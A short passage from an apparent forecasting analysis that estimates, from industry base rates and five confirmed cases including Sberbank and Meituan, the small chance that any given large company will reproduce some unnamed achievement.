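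Only one of the five confirmed reproducers, Sberbank, belongs to the industries in the last row. A fifth of 25% is 5%, and the forecast is raised to 7% to allow for a founder-led carmaker that might spend as freely as Meituan did. Spread over several hundred large companies, that gives each a chance of a few in ten thousand at most, unless it has government backing or a controlling owner determined to try.
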